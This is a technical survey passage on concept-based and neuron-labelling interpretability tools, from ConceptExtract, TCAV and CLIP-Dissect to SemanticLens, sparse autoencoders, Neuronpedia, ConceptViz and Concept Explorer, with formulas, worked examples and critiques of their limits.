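One way to deal with incoherent clusters is to have a person decide which image patches belong together. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents ConceptExtract, a tool for doing this. It cuts images into patches and embeds them much as ACE does, then displays similar patches side by side. The user can colour the patches by whether the model got them right, which helps to find concepts connected with errors.

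Suppose the user notices that the model often misclassifies patches with orange and black stripes. They mark a few striped patches as positive examples and a few other patches as negative. A small network, with one convolutional layer and one pooling layer, learns from these and gives every patch a confidence between 0 and 1. The user looks for patches that the small network rated confidently but wrongly, adds them to the examples, and trains it again. Each round takes about 50 seconds. The recommended schedule starts with 10 positive and 10 negative examples and adds four of each in each of three more rounds, for a total of 44 labels.

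Zhao and colleagues tested the method on road scenes with lost cargo, where existing labels identify each object. Having a person choose the examples gave better results than the usual automatic strategy of labelling the patches with the least certain predictions. For "standard objects", labelling about 3% of the data was enough for roughly 80 of the top 100 patches to be correct. "Bobby cars", a kind of toy car, were much harder. Even with all the data labelled, precision fell below one half beyond the top 50.

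The embeddings seem to be the cause. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the road model's embeddings with those of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, precision in the top 50 rose from about 0.4 to 0.7 for bobby cars and from 0.5 to 0.9 for dogs. The road model only has to separate cargo, road and background, so its task doesn't require it to represent different kinds of cargo. Difficulty extracting a concept can therefore be a sign that the model doesn't represent it distinctly. Using another network's embeddings gives cleaner groups but loses this information.

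In one case, a user noticed that the road model sometimes missed cargo in the shade of a tree, defined a "shadow" concept, and found that the model did worse on images containing it. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on images with artificial shadows. The overlap between the predicted and true cargo areas, measured by Jaccard similarity, rose from 50.6% to 53.1%, and in a second model from 57.4% to 58.6%. They report no comparison model given the same extra training on unaltered images, so the shadows may not account for the whole gain.

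ConceptExtract also gave "human face" a high TCAV score for the class "tench" in ResNet-101. Summit had shown the same link in InceptionV1, which suggests that the link comes from the anglers in the training photographs rather than from either network's design.

This approach finds only the concepts that someone thinks to label. Ghorbani and colleagues developed ACE partly to avoid this limit.

### What the settings change

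| Setting | ACE | ConceptExplainer | ConceptExtract (ImageNet example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | mixed_8 of Inception-V3 | mixed4c of GoogLeNet | Last convolutional layer of ResNet-101 |
| Segments per image | 15, 50 and 80 | 15, 50 and 80 | About 12 |
| Groups | 25 per class, then filtered | 10 per class, then filtered | One for each concept the user defines |

The choice of layer affects which patches are grouped together. Early layers are better at matching colours and textures, while later layers are better at matching objects. Ghorbani and colleagues chose mixed_8 as a compromise.

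A concept's apparent influence can also reverse between layers. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Elements, a set of synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes with known class definitions. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in another. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, "striped" had a positive influence on the tiger and leopard classes in a late layer but no clear effect in earlier ones, although a linear classifier could detect stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested.

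Across 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes, the layers were evenly split in 2.1% of cases, and at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest in 14% of cases. ConceptExplainer's default analysis uses one layer, so a user would have to rerun it on other layers to notice these disagreements.

Segment size determines whether a patch can contain a whole wheel or only some rubber. SLIC works from colour and position, so a segment may also cut across objects. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that the fill value can bias ACE's results. If the random counterexamples are whole photographs, for instance, the linear classifier can separate them from the patches partly by the grey filling, and the CAV will then partly represent "has a grey border".

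Using too few clusters groups different concepts together, while using too many splits one concept into several. ACE identified wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network treats these surfaces differently or whether the three clusters should be one.

The counterexamples help define the concept, because a CAV represents a contrast. Kim and colleagues use this in relative CAVs, for example by training "striped" against dotted and meshed textures instead of random images. A poor choice of counterexamples can leave the CAV almost meaningless. Nicolson and colleagues tried to find CAVs for medical concepts in a skin-cancer classifier. With random images as counterexamples, the linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, where 50% is chance. With images that doctors had marked as lacking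 the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%. Classifiers for rulers and dark corners, which have nothing to do with the disease, reached 80–90%. A tool that reports a TCAV score without the linear classifier's accuracy omits a basic check on the CAV.

### How much the score depends on the random examples

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved under mild assumptions that the variance of the CAVs used in TCAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Ten times as many examples therefore cut the variance to about a tenth. Experiments on images, text, tables and models that combine images with text showed the same pattern.

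The TCAV score often didn't settle in the same way; its variance fell at first and then levelled off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images whose true sensitivity is close to zero. An image with an estimated sensitivity of +0.01 counts fully towards the score and one with −0.01 doesn't count at all, so a very small error in the CAV can change whether an image counts. Averaging over a class's images doesn't remove the problem, because they all share the same CAV and an error in it can affect many of them at once.

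For a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau advise using as many random examples as possible. They also advise computing the direction as the difference between the average activations of the concept examples and the random ones, which is much faster than training a classifier. For a stable TCAV score, they advise dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores. With s independent runs, the variance falls as 1/s.

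Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object to dividing the examples because each CAV then learns from fewer of them and is noisier. They replace the yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply. With α = 10, sensitivities of +0.1 and −0.1 count as 0.84 and 0.16, while +0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.54 and 0.46. As the CAV improves, votes for examples with sensitivities near zero therefore settle near one half.

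Assuming normally distributed errors, Schnoor and colleagues derive a value of α with which a single CAV, trained on all the examples, gives the same average as many separate runs, with no more variance. With a second value of α, each vote equals the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. The two papers recommend different scores, so their advice conflicts less than it appears to. Averaging over runs still makes sense for the original count, which ConceptExplainer uses.

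### When one direction stands for two concepts

If two concepts usually occur together, even a stable CAV for one will partly represent the other. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with two versions of Elements. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, though they could also be other colours. The class "striped triangles" depended only on texture and shape in both versions, yet "red" got a high TCAV score in the second.

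Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. This shows that the network does not need red to recognize a triangle, but red could still raise the output a little, which would be reasonable if everything red in the data is a triangle. TCAV measures that kind of sensitivity. It is safer to conclude that the score cannot separate the influence of red from that of triangles.

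Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to pull such directions apart. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties often appear together, and their CAVs are similar. The researchers train all the CAVs at once and make the following quantity small:

L = L_CAV + λ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how badly the directions fit their concepts. Each row of C is one CAV, so CCᵀ contains the similarity of every pair, and the second term is zero when all the directions are at right angles to each other. If the weight λ is too large, the directions will be separated but no longer match their concepts. In tests on two networks, the CAVs became almost perfectly orthogonal and remained nearly as good at detecting their concepts.

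Forcing concept directions apart is useful for editing, because adding "necktie" to a generated face is then less likely to also add a moustache. It is less clearly an improvement for someone who wants to know what the network has learned, because if the network represents beards and neckties with overlapping directions, separating them hides the overlap.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that scoring concepts one at a time is a mistake. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artefact, then examined it using images where they had added the artefact mostly to melanomas. The classifier could not have learned to rely on the artefact, but two CAV-based scores still assigned the artefact substantial importance. In a similar test with a timestamp, one of these scores varied between 0.5% and 11% of the total importance across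 sets of images.

Their method, ICON, considers all the concepts together with the outcome. It divides up the variance in a layer's activations, assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor, and reports how much remains unexplained. It attributed less than 1% of the variance to each artefact. In simulations with known answers, its error in the second-to-last layer was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (complete disagreement).

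ICON needs images labelled for every concept, and ACE's unnamed clusters do not provide those labels. It also measures how much of a layer's variance a concept accounts for, not the concept's effect on the output. Rane and colleagues connect the two by following each concept through the layers. The microscope artefact appeared in the early layers of both the clean classifier and one that had learned to rely on the artefact, but it persisted to the final output only in the second.

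## Naming neurons with a word list or a second model

NeuroCartography and ACE produce groups without names. A person can name a few dozen groups by hand, but the last convolutional layer of ResNet50v2 alone has 2,048 neurons, so later tools assign names automatically from a list. These tools need data on which images contain each concept on the list. The data can come from human labels or from a second model trained on both images and text.

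### Names from human labels

Network Dissection, a 2017 method described in *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), relies on images in which people have marked each pixel with the concepts it belongs to. For each neuron, the program selects the places where the activation is in the neuron's top 0.5% across all the images, then measures their overlap with the pixels marked with a concept such as "dog". If the Jaccard similarity exceeds 0.04, the neuron counts as a dog detector. This threshold is low, since two 100-pixel regions need to share only eight pixels to exceed it.

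ConceptTracer, which Knauer and colleagues applied to emergency-department records, uses diagnostic codes as labels. It gives every pair of neuron i and concept j two scores:

saliency(i, j) = Î(aᵢ, bⱼ)

selectivity(i, j) = saliency(i, j) / Σ꜀ saliency(i, c)

Here aᵢ lists the neuron's activations for all hospital visits, and bⱼ records which visits have the diagnosis. Î is their normalised mutual information, which runs from 0, when the two are unrelated, to 1. If a neuron's saliency is 0.06 for heart failure, 0.03 for obesity and 0.01 for depression, its selectivity for heart failure is 0.6. A neuron with a saliency of 0.001 for heart failure and 0 for everything else has a selectivity of 1, which is why the tool needs both scores. Mutual information also has no sign, so a neuron that is inactive for heart-failure patients can score as high as one that is active for them.

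TabPFN's 4,608 neurons and the 354 finest codes make 1.6 million pairs. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 80,000 would pass by chance. Knauer and colleagues therefore shuffle the diagnoses among the visits, keeping each visit's set of diagnoses together, and recompute the scores. They correct the p-values using the highest score in each shuffle, so a pair passes only if shuffled data rarely produce a score that high for any pair. The dashboard shows the pairs that pass for the whole network, for chosen layers, for one neuron or for one concept, and highlights those that no other pair beats on both scores.

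Fewer than 1% of neurons passed this test. The best pairs were spread across early, middle and late layers. One neuron in the first layer was more strongly associated with electrolyte disorders than with volume depletion, although the input table has a single column for fluid and electrolyte disorders. Knauer and colleagues consider this consistent with the network separating conditions that the column combines, but the neuron may simply be copying the column. If most patients flagged in that column have electrolyte disorders, a copy of it would have the same stronger association.

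### Names from CLIP

CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. It can therefore score how well any word matches any image, which removes the need for human labels.

Oikarinen and Weng's method, CLIP-Dissect, uses these scores to name neurons. For a word t and a neuron k, it computes:

score(t, k) = Σₓ log[1 + p(x ∈ Bₖ)(p(t|x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

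p(t|x) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for image x, in competition with every other word on the list. p(x ∈ Bₖ) is the image's weight as an example of what the neuron detects. It falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. If the word doesn't fit an image at all, the sum loses 6.2 for the top image but only 3.5 for the hundredth, so a few odd images far down the ranking do limited damage. The last term, with λ = 1, lowers the score of words that also fit the images of many other neurons. The word with the highest score becomes the neuron's name.

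Oikarinen and Weng tested the names on the final layer of a ResNet-50, where each neuron stands for an ImageNet class and the right name is known. They measured how similar the chosen and correct names were, using a separate language model's embeddings:

| Word list | Images | Average similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 common English words | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common English words | ImageNet | 0.47 |
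| 20,000 common English words | ImageNet | 0.53 |
| 20,000 common English words | CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 0.37 |
| The 1,000 class names | ImageNet | 0.97 |

The network is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the words and images the researchers supplied. With the class names as the list, 95% of the neurons got exactly the right name. Oikarinen and Weng also found that the description was a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen hidden neurons, which have no official names to compare with.

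CLIP-Dissect named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons using images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds. The images that most activated two heron neurons showed dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP's scores for "heron" apparently rose and fell across the CIFAR-100 images in much the same way as the neurons' activations. A user looking at the top images would have had good reason to reject the name "heron", even though it was correct.

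### CAN: names in a hierarchy

*CAN* (Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024; a different team from ConceptViz's) uses CLIP-Dissect's scores to compare two vision models. It arranges the words with WordNet, a database that links each term to a broader one, and adds any broader terms missing from the list. A user can then compare the models on "animal", "dog" or individual breeds. The program scores every word separately, so a neuron can count as a detector of "husky" without counting as a detector of "dog".

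CAN counts a neuron as detecting a concept if the score is above 0.16. For each concept, it shows the share of a layer's neurons that detect it, which reveals redundancy. For each neuron, it shows the share of concepts at one level of the hierarchy that the neuron detects, which helps find polysemantic neurons.

Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 550 classes of artificial objects and another on its 450 natural classes. Both models had neurons for underwater scenes, which matched "snorkel" and "oxygen mask" in the first model and anemone fish and sea slugs in the second. These matches are what one would expect from the training data, so the comparison is a reasonable check on the method.

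They also found that concepts had far fewer detectors in a vision transformer, a newer type of network, than in a ResNet-50. This result is less certain because it depends on the threshold of 0.16, which comes from a user study of CLIP-Dissect. CAN's designers say the threshold should ideally be calibrated across several models, but they did not do this. If a transformer's scores are lower overall, its neurons will seem to detect fewer concepts. CAN also summarises each activation map by its maximum, whereas Oikarinen and Weng used the average, so the threshold may not carry over exactly even for a ResNet. Users can adjust the threshold with a slider.

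Three colleagues who tried the tool found it intuitive but disagreed about the hierarchy. One preferred to work down from the broadest term, while another thought the display gave too little room to deeper levels.

Some labels were clearly wrong. Neurons that respond to dogs matched "Tyson", "Leo" and "Bailey", and many animal pictures got words such as "juvenile" or "adult". Li and colleagues suspect that CLIP learned the dog names from captions on pet photos. An ImageNet classifier sees no captions, so these labels reflect CLIP's training data rather than anything the classifier learned.

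### SemanticLens: neurons in a second model's space

SemanticLens also relies on a model such as CLIP, but it gives each neuron an embedding before using any word list. It then uses the same embeddings for searching, labelling and comparing models. Fraunhofer HHI, the German institute where its developers work, offers an online demo and lists the paper as published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025.

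Dreyer and colleagues compute the embedding in three steps:

1. Find the images that activate the neuron most. On ImageNet, 30 are enough for the result to settle.
2. Crop each image to the part that matters. An algorithm called concept relevance propagation traces the neuron's activation back to the pixels, and the crop keeps every pixel that contributes at least 1% as much as the strongest one. The algorithm doesn't yet work for vision transformers, so there the program uses enlarged activation maps.
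3. Embed the crops with the second model, usually Mobile-CLIP, and average the results.

For neuron k with example set Eₖ and second model F, the embedding is:

ϑₖ = (1/|Eₖ|) Σ F(x), summed over the images x in Eₖ

Cropping matters because much of a whole photograph has no effect on the neuron. Neurons for noses and eyes both respond to portraits, and only the crops show that they detect different things.

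To search for a concept, the user enters text or an image, which the second model turns into a probe embedding. The program returns the neuron whose embedding has the highest value of:

s(ϑ_probe, ϑ) − s(ϑ_null, ϑ)

Here s is cosine similarity. For text, the null embedding comes from an empty template such as "an image of a close up of". Suppose neuron A has a similarity of 0.25 to "watermark" and 0.22 to the empty template, and neuron B has 0.24 and 0.15. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 0.03 for A and 0.09 for B, so B ranks first. A ranks lower because it is almost as similar to any text about an image as it is to "watermark". In ResNet50v2, a search for "person" found a neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin, which would be relevant to someone checking the model for bias.

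To label a neuron, the program runs the same calculation in the other direction. It embeds every word on a list and gives the neuron the word with the highest value, or no label if that value is below a threshold, such as 0.025. The null embedding affects which neurons a search ranks first, but it can't change which word has the highest value for a given neuron, because the program subtracts the same amount from every word's value. For labelling, it only affects whether the highest value passes the threshold.

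To compare model M with model N, the program finds the closest match in N for each of M's neurons and averages the similarities:

S(M→N) = (1/|M|) Σ max s(ϑ, ϑ′), summed over the neurons ϑ of M, with the maximum over the neurons ϑ′ of N

The score depends on the direction of comparison. If M has one neuron for dogs and one for cars, N has only a dog neuron, and dogs and cars have a similarity of 0.2, then S(M→N) is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, while S(N→M) is 1. The score ignores how many neurons a model has for a concept, since a hundred dog neurons in one model can all match a single dog neuron in the other.

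By this measure, a ResNet50 trained for 90 epochs (passes through the data) was generally less similar to three ResNet50s trained for 300 or 600 epochs than those three were to each other. The last layer of a ResNet50 was also more similar to that of a VGG-16, a different kind of network, than to that of the smaller ResNet34.

### Clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy

Dreyer and colleagues use the same embeddings to estimate how easy neurons are to understand. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a neuron's example images. With n examples, it can be calculated without going through the pairs:

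clarity = n/(n − 1) × (‖v̄‖² − 1/n)

Here v̄ is the average of the embeddings after each has been scaled to length 1. Thirty identical images give a clarity of 1, and thirty unrelated ones give about 0. Polysemanticity compares the two clusters of a neuron's examples described earlier. Redundancy is the average similarity between each neuron in a layer and its nearest neighbour. A wider layer offers more candidates for nearest neighbour, so some of the redundancy that Dreyer and colleagues found in large networks may be due to width alone.

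Three online studies validated the measures. In the similarity study, people saw three sets of images, two from the same neuron and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 85.6% of the time, and the second model's embeddings were right over 97% of the time. In the clarity study, people rated how easy it was to see a common theme. In the polysemanticity study, they said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none.

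The correlations with human judgements mentioned earlier were calculated from filtered data. Dreyer and colleagues kept 218 of 306 sets of answers, and only 59 of 108 in the similarity study. Most of the filters removed people who did badly on questions with known answers, which is sensible for paid online work. But the similarity study also excluded people whose confidence rose when the odd set looked more similar to the others. Dropping answers that contradict expectations could make the agreement look better than it was. The studies tested whether the measures match people's impressions of the example images, not how the network uses the neuron.

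The measures can also guide training. When Dreyer and colleagues penalised large activations while training a ResNet34 on 26 classes, clarity rose from 45% to 60% and redundancy fell from 84% to 45%. In a version of VGG-13, however, redundancy rose from 79% to 83%.

### When an average lands between two meanings

Averaging across the images works well for a neuron with one meaning, because differences in background tend to cancel out. But if the neuron is polysemantic, averaging can produce a meaning that none of the images has.

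Suppose a neuron responds to cats and cars, and its top 30 images show 15 of each. For simplicity, let each embedding have two numbers, with every cat at (1, 0) and every car at (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a similarity of 0.71 to both "cat" and "car". Now suppose the word list includes "jaguar", which is both an animal and a make of car, and the second model places it at (0.7, 0.7). Its similarity to the average is 1, so the program labels the neuron "jaguar", even if no image shows a jaguar of either kind. With 20 cats and 10 cars, "jaguar" still has the highest similarity, at 0.95 compared with 0.89 for "cat".

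On a map, this neuron could end up next to an unrelated one. In a search for "cat", it would rank below every neuron that responds only to cats, so a user who looks only at the top results might miss it.

The interpretability measures do reveal the problem. The neuron's clarity is 0.48, and its polysemanticity is 1, the value for two clusters at right angles. Clarity depends on the length of the average, which is 0.71 here instead of 1. Cosine similarity ignores this length, so neither the search nor the label reflects it, and a user needs the measures as well as the label to notice the problem.

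Dreyer and colleagues' own benchmark suggests that this matters in practice. For each word on a list, they had an image generator produce 40 pictures and recorded each neuron's average activation on them. A label scores 1 if its pictures activate the neuron more than any other word's pictures do, and 0 if they activate it least. The table gives average scores for 200 neurons in the last layer of two networks. INVERT compares activations with human labels.

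| Network | Word list | Random labels | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2 | Paco (object parts and attributes) | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| ResNet50v2 | Broden (mixed concepts) | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| ResNet50v2 | ImageNet classes | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| VGG13 | Paco | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| VGG13 | Broden | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
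| VGG13 | ImageNet classes | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

SemanticLens does best on object parts, probably because of the cropping, and worst on VGG13 with the other two lists. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that VGG neurons have less consistent examples, which makes their averages noisy. They propose giving the strongest examples more weight, as CLIP-Dissect does. That could reduce noise, but if a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the weighted average will still lie between the two. Labelling each cluster of examples separately would address this more directly, and the program already computes the clusters to measure polysemanticity.

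A label can score well on a benchmark and still be too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. Pictures of dogs activate it as strongly as pictures of pets in general, so "dog" would score as well as "pet" on a test like this one. Looking only at the top images can lead to a label that is too broad, because "animal" fits all of them too.

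### Gaps in the word list and in the second model

If the right word is missing from the list, CLIP-Dissect returns the best of the remaining words. SemanticLens can instead leave the neuron unlabelled, which Dreyer and colleagues consider useful because the user then knows which neurons to inspect. Among the unlabelled neurons that mattered for the class "ox", they found some that responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. But a neuron stays unlabelled only if nothing on the list is close enough. Had the list included "tree", the palm neuron might have received that label and gone uninspected.

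A concept can also seem to be missing from the network because the second model fails to recognise it. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, found no neuron in ResNet50v2 that matched Angus or Hereford cattle. This could happen even if the network had learned the breeds, because Mobile-CLIP might not recognise them from cropped patches, or the network might represent each breed with several neurons together.

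SemanticLens describes the network using the similarities that the second model computes between images and text. A search of ResNet50v2 for "Hamburg" found neurons that respond to harbour scenes. Dreyer and colleagues present this as an abstract representation of a city, but ImageNet has no class for Hamburg. More likely, the neurons detect ships and docks, and Mobile-CLIP associates these with Hamburg. Changing the second model also changes the labels. In the benchmark, SemanticLens averaged 0.54 with Mobile-CLIP, 0.52 with OpenAI's original CLIP and 0.49 with a version trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images.

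The problem is worse in specialised fields. Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect may not work well for networks that classify astronomical images, for example, and expect better or more specialised models to help. Dreyer and colleagues advise choosing a second model that suits the field. They examined a skin-cancer classifier with WhyLesionCLIP, which was trained on images of skin lesions. A specialised model recognises more of the relevant concepts, but it may have learned the same false associations as the network under study if both were trained on similar photographs. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the second model can distort the analysis.

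If no suitable model exists, one suggestion is to embed the examples with the studied network itself, though its embedding space may be less well organised. An image classifier has no text network, so users could search with example images but no longer with words.

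## Browsing sparse-autoencoder features in language models

Most explorers for language models display features learned by a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons, mainly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) calls this polysemanticity widespread in large language models, so a browser that gave every neuron one short description would misdescribe many of them.

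In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. They published the features in a browser, which Kerrigan and colleagues believe was the first tool for ranking and exploring them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. Every layer reads the list and adds something to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2b, the list has 2,304 entries. To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers freeze the language model, run a large amount of text through it and record the lists at one layer. The autoencoder learns to rewrite each list x in two steps:

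f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b_dec

The encoder first computes one number for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, fᵢ, is the activation of feature i on this token. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction vᵢ by its activation and adds up the results. The directions are the columns of W_dec and stay the same for every token.

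Training makes the following quantity small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rewritten list. The second is the total activation, and its weight λ sets how strongly training favours using few features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rewrite the list (3, 4) exactly, either as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second or as 5 times the third. The total activation is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature. The penalty only works if the directions have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower it by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

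The penalty also makes activations too small. If only the third direction is active, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the feature's activation is 4.5 instead of 5. A k-sparse autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations. Kerrigan and colleagues used this type for SAEfarer, with k = 8, so each token activates 8 of the 6,144 features.

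Both versions of the training reward accurate rewriting with few active features, without reference to concepts, so the result can divide a concept in odd ways. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026; a different team from TCAV's) describes two features of Gemma-2-9b. One is active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The other is active only on "state". The pressure for sparsity could explain this, since training penalizes one active feature for "state" less than two. Each feature looks sensible by itself, and an expert noticed the gap only by reading the two side by side.

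### Neuronpedia

Many of the systems for language models get their data from Neuronpedia, a public website created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. It began as a place for volunteers to explain neurons and, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, later switched to hosting sparse autoencoders and tools for studying them. Neuronpedia became open source in March 2025, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

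The site now holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data, and users can search over 50 million features and other directions. It covers models including GPT-2 Small, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Closed models such as Claude are missing because outsiders cannot record their activations.

Each feature has its own page, which shows the texts that activate the feature most, the tokens it makes more likely, how often it is active, and a box for testing new text. On Neuronpedia's page for feature 6758 in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, GPT-4o-mini's description is "phrases related to browser functionality and web services". The page also lists the features with the highest cosine similarity to this one.

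Users can type a concept to find the features whose descriptions are closest in meaning, or enter a passage to find the features most active on it. A wrong description can make the concept search miss a feature, but it doesn't affect the passage search, which runs the model on the passage.

The move from neurons to features is incomplete. In November 2026, Neuronpedia added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. It also added *ICA Lens*, which looks for directions that respond selectively to certain words or topics without training a sparse autoencoder.

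Kim and colleagues complain that Neuronpedia gives little guidance on which of its thousands of features to inspect for failures. People who are just browsing have a similar problem knowing where to start. In ConceptViz, users start by typing a concept, while in Concept Explorer they start from an overview of all the features.

### ConceptViz: from a typed concept to a feature

ConceptViz, designed by Li and colleagues, covers 425,984 features from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2b, 16,384 in each of 26 layers. The feature descriptions come from Neuronpedia. GPT-4o-mini wrote each one after seeing the passages that most activated its feature, out of 36,864 passages of 128 tokens. An OpenAI embedding model then turned each description into a list of 3,072 numbers.

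The user types a concept, and GPT-4o can suggest a clearer wording. In one example, a user typed "plant" and accepted the suggestion "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". The program embeds the query and ranks all features by the cosine similarity between their descriptions and the query.

Each layer has its own autoencoder, so the user next has to choose a layer. The program counts how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 best-matching features come from each layer, ranks the layers on each count, and averages the three ranks:

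AvgRank(layer) = ⅓ [Rank(top 10) + Rank(top 100) + Rank(top 1,000)]

Li and colleagues rank layers by three counts to balance close matches against broader ones. A layer that comes first, third and second on these counts has an average rank of 2. The top-10 count separates few layers, though, because ten features can come from at most ten of the 26 layers, which leaves at least 16 tied at zero.

A high rank means that many of the layer's features have descriptions close to the query, not that the layer matters most for the concept. For "plant", the matches were concentrated in the early layers. The user chose layer 4 and found feature 983, described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". One of the passages that strongly activated it used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature seems to respond mainly to the word itself, which would be natural so early in the network. Its description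 mentions only the botanical meaning.

After choosing a layer, the user sees its 16,384 features on a UMAP map of the description embeddings. A pin marks the query, and the program highlights the features that match it. To divide the map into regions, ConceptViz repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. For clusters with a and b members whose centres are a distance D apart, the added spread is:

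ab/(a + b) × D²

The merge penalty is D²/2 for two single features a distance D apart, and 50D² for two clusters of 100 features at the same distance. Large clusters therefore merge late, which keeps cluster sizes fairly even. The program stops at 90, 30 and 10 clusters, which average 182, 546 and 1,638 features respectively. Each coarse cluster is a union of finer ones, so zooming in divides a region without moving features between regions.

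The program names each cluster with the five words that score highest on:

(share of the cluster's words) × log(number of clusters / number of clusters that use the word)

With 30 clusters, a word that appears in all of them scores zero, because log(30/30) = 0. If a word appears in only three, its score is its share multiplied by log(30/3), or about 2.3. This weighting keeps stock phrases such as "references to" out of the region names, but they remain in the descriptions and can still affect the embeddings and therefore the map.

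Everything up to this point has relied on descriptions, so the user still needs ConceptViz's tests on new text and on the model's output.

### Concept Explorer: landmarks and their neighbourhoods

Marcílio-Jr and Eler built Concept Explorer for people who don't yet know what to search for. They used an autoencoder with 36,864 features for layer 27 of SmolLM2. GPT-5-mini described the features, and an embedding model converted the descriptions into vectors.

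A single map of 36,864 points would be cluttered. Marcílio-Jr and Eler therefore use HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP, to pick out representative features, which they call landmarks. HUMAP works as follows:

1. Connect each description to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, with a weight pᵢⱼ that is higher for closer pairs.
2. Turn the weights into probabilities, Tᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ / Σₘ pᵢₘ. If a description has three neighbours with weights 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the probabilities of moving to them are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.
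3. Take many random walks from description to description using these probabilities. The descriptions that the walks visit most often become the landmarks.
4. Compare landmarks by how much their neighbourhoods overlap, and use UMAP to place them on a map.
5. Repeat the process on the landmarks to get a smaller set for the next level up.

For the fourth step, a matrix R records which descriptions belong to each landmark's neighbourhood. The program computes:

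S = 1 − RᵀR / max(RᵀR)

If R contains only ones and zeros, each entry of RᵀR is the number of descriptions that two landmarks share. When the largest entry is 40, S is 0.75 for two landmarks that share 10 descriptions and 1 for two that share none. Marcílio-Jr and Eler call S a similarity, but it works as a distance, since more overlap gives a lower value.

The random walks also assign each landmark a region of influence on the level below. When the user selects a landmark, the program draws a new map of the features in its region. In one example, a landmark for symbols and markers had 20 features in its region. The new map separated them into programming tokens and symbols, placeholder markers, and list separators.

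Random walks visit crowded areas most often, so landmarks tend to be features with typical descriptions. Features with unusual descriptions are less likely to appear in the overview, and the user has to drill down to find them. Concept Explorer offers three clues for finding what its designers call rare concepts: a position far from any dense group, a small region of influence, and the similarity of the concept's description to others.

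All three clues come from the descriptions. The program's only inputs are each feature's number, its description, the embedding of that description and the feature's top 16 passages, so it has no record of how often a feature is active. A feature that is active on one token in a million could have many close neighbours if GPT-5-mini described it as detecting full stops, and a very common feature could look rare because its description is odd. To find out whether a feature is rare, the user needs its activation frequency, which Neuronpedia and SAEfarer both display.

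### Maps of descriptions

ConceptViz and Concept Explorer position features by the text of their explanations rather than the model's geometry, so neighbouring features may be unrelated inside the model.

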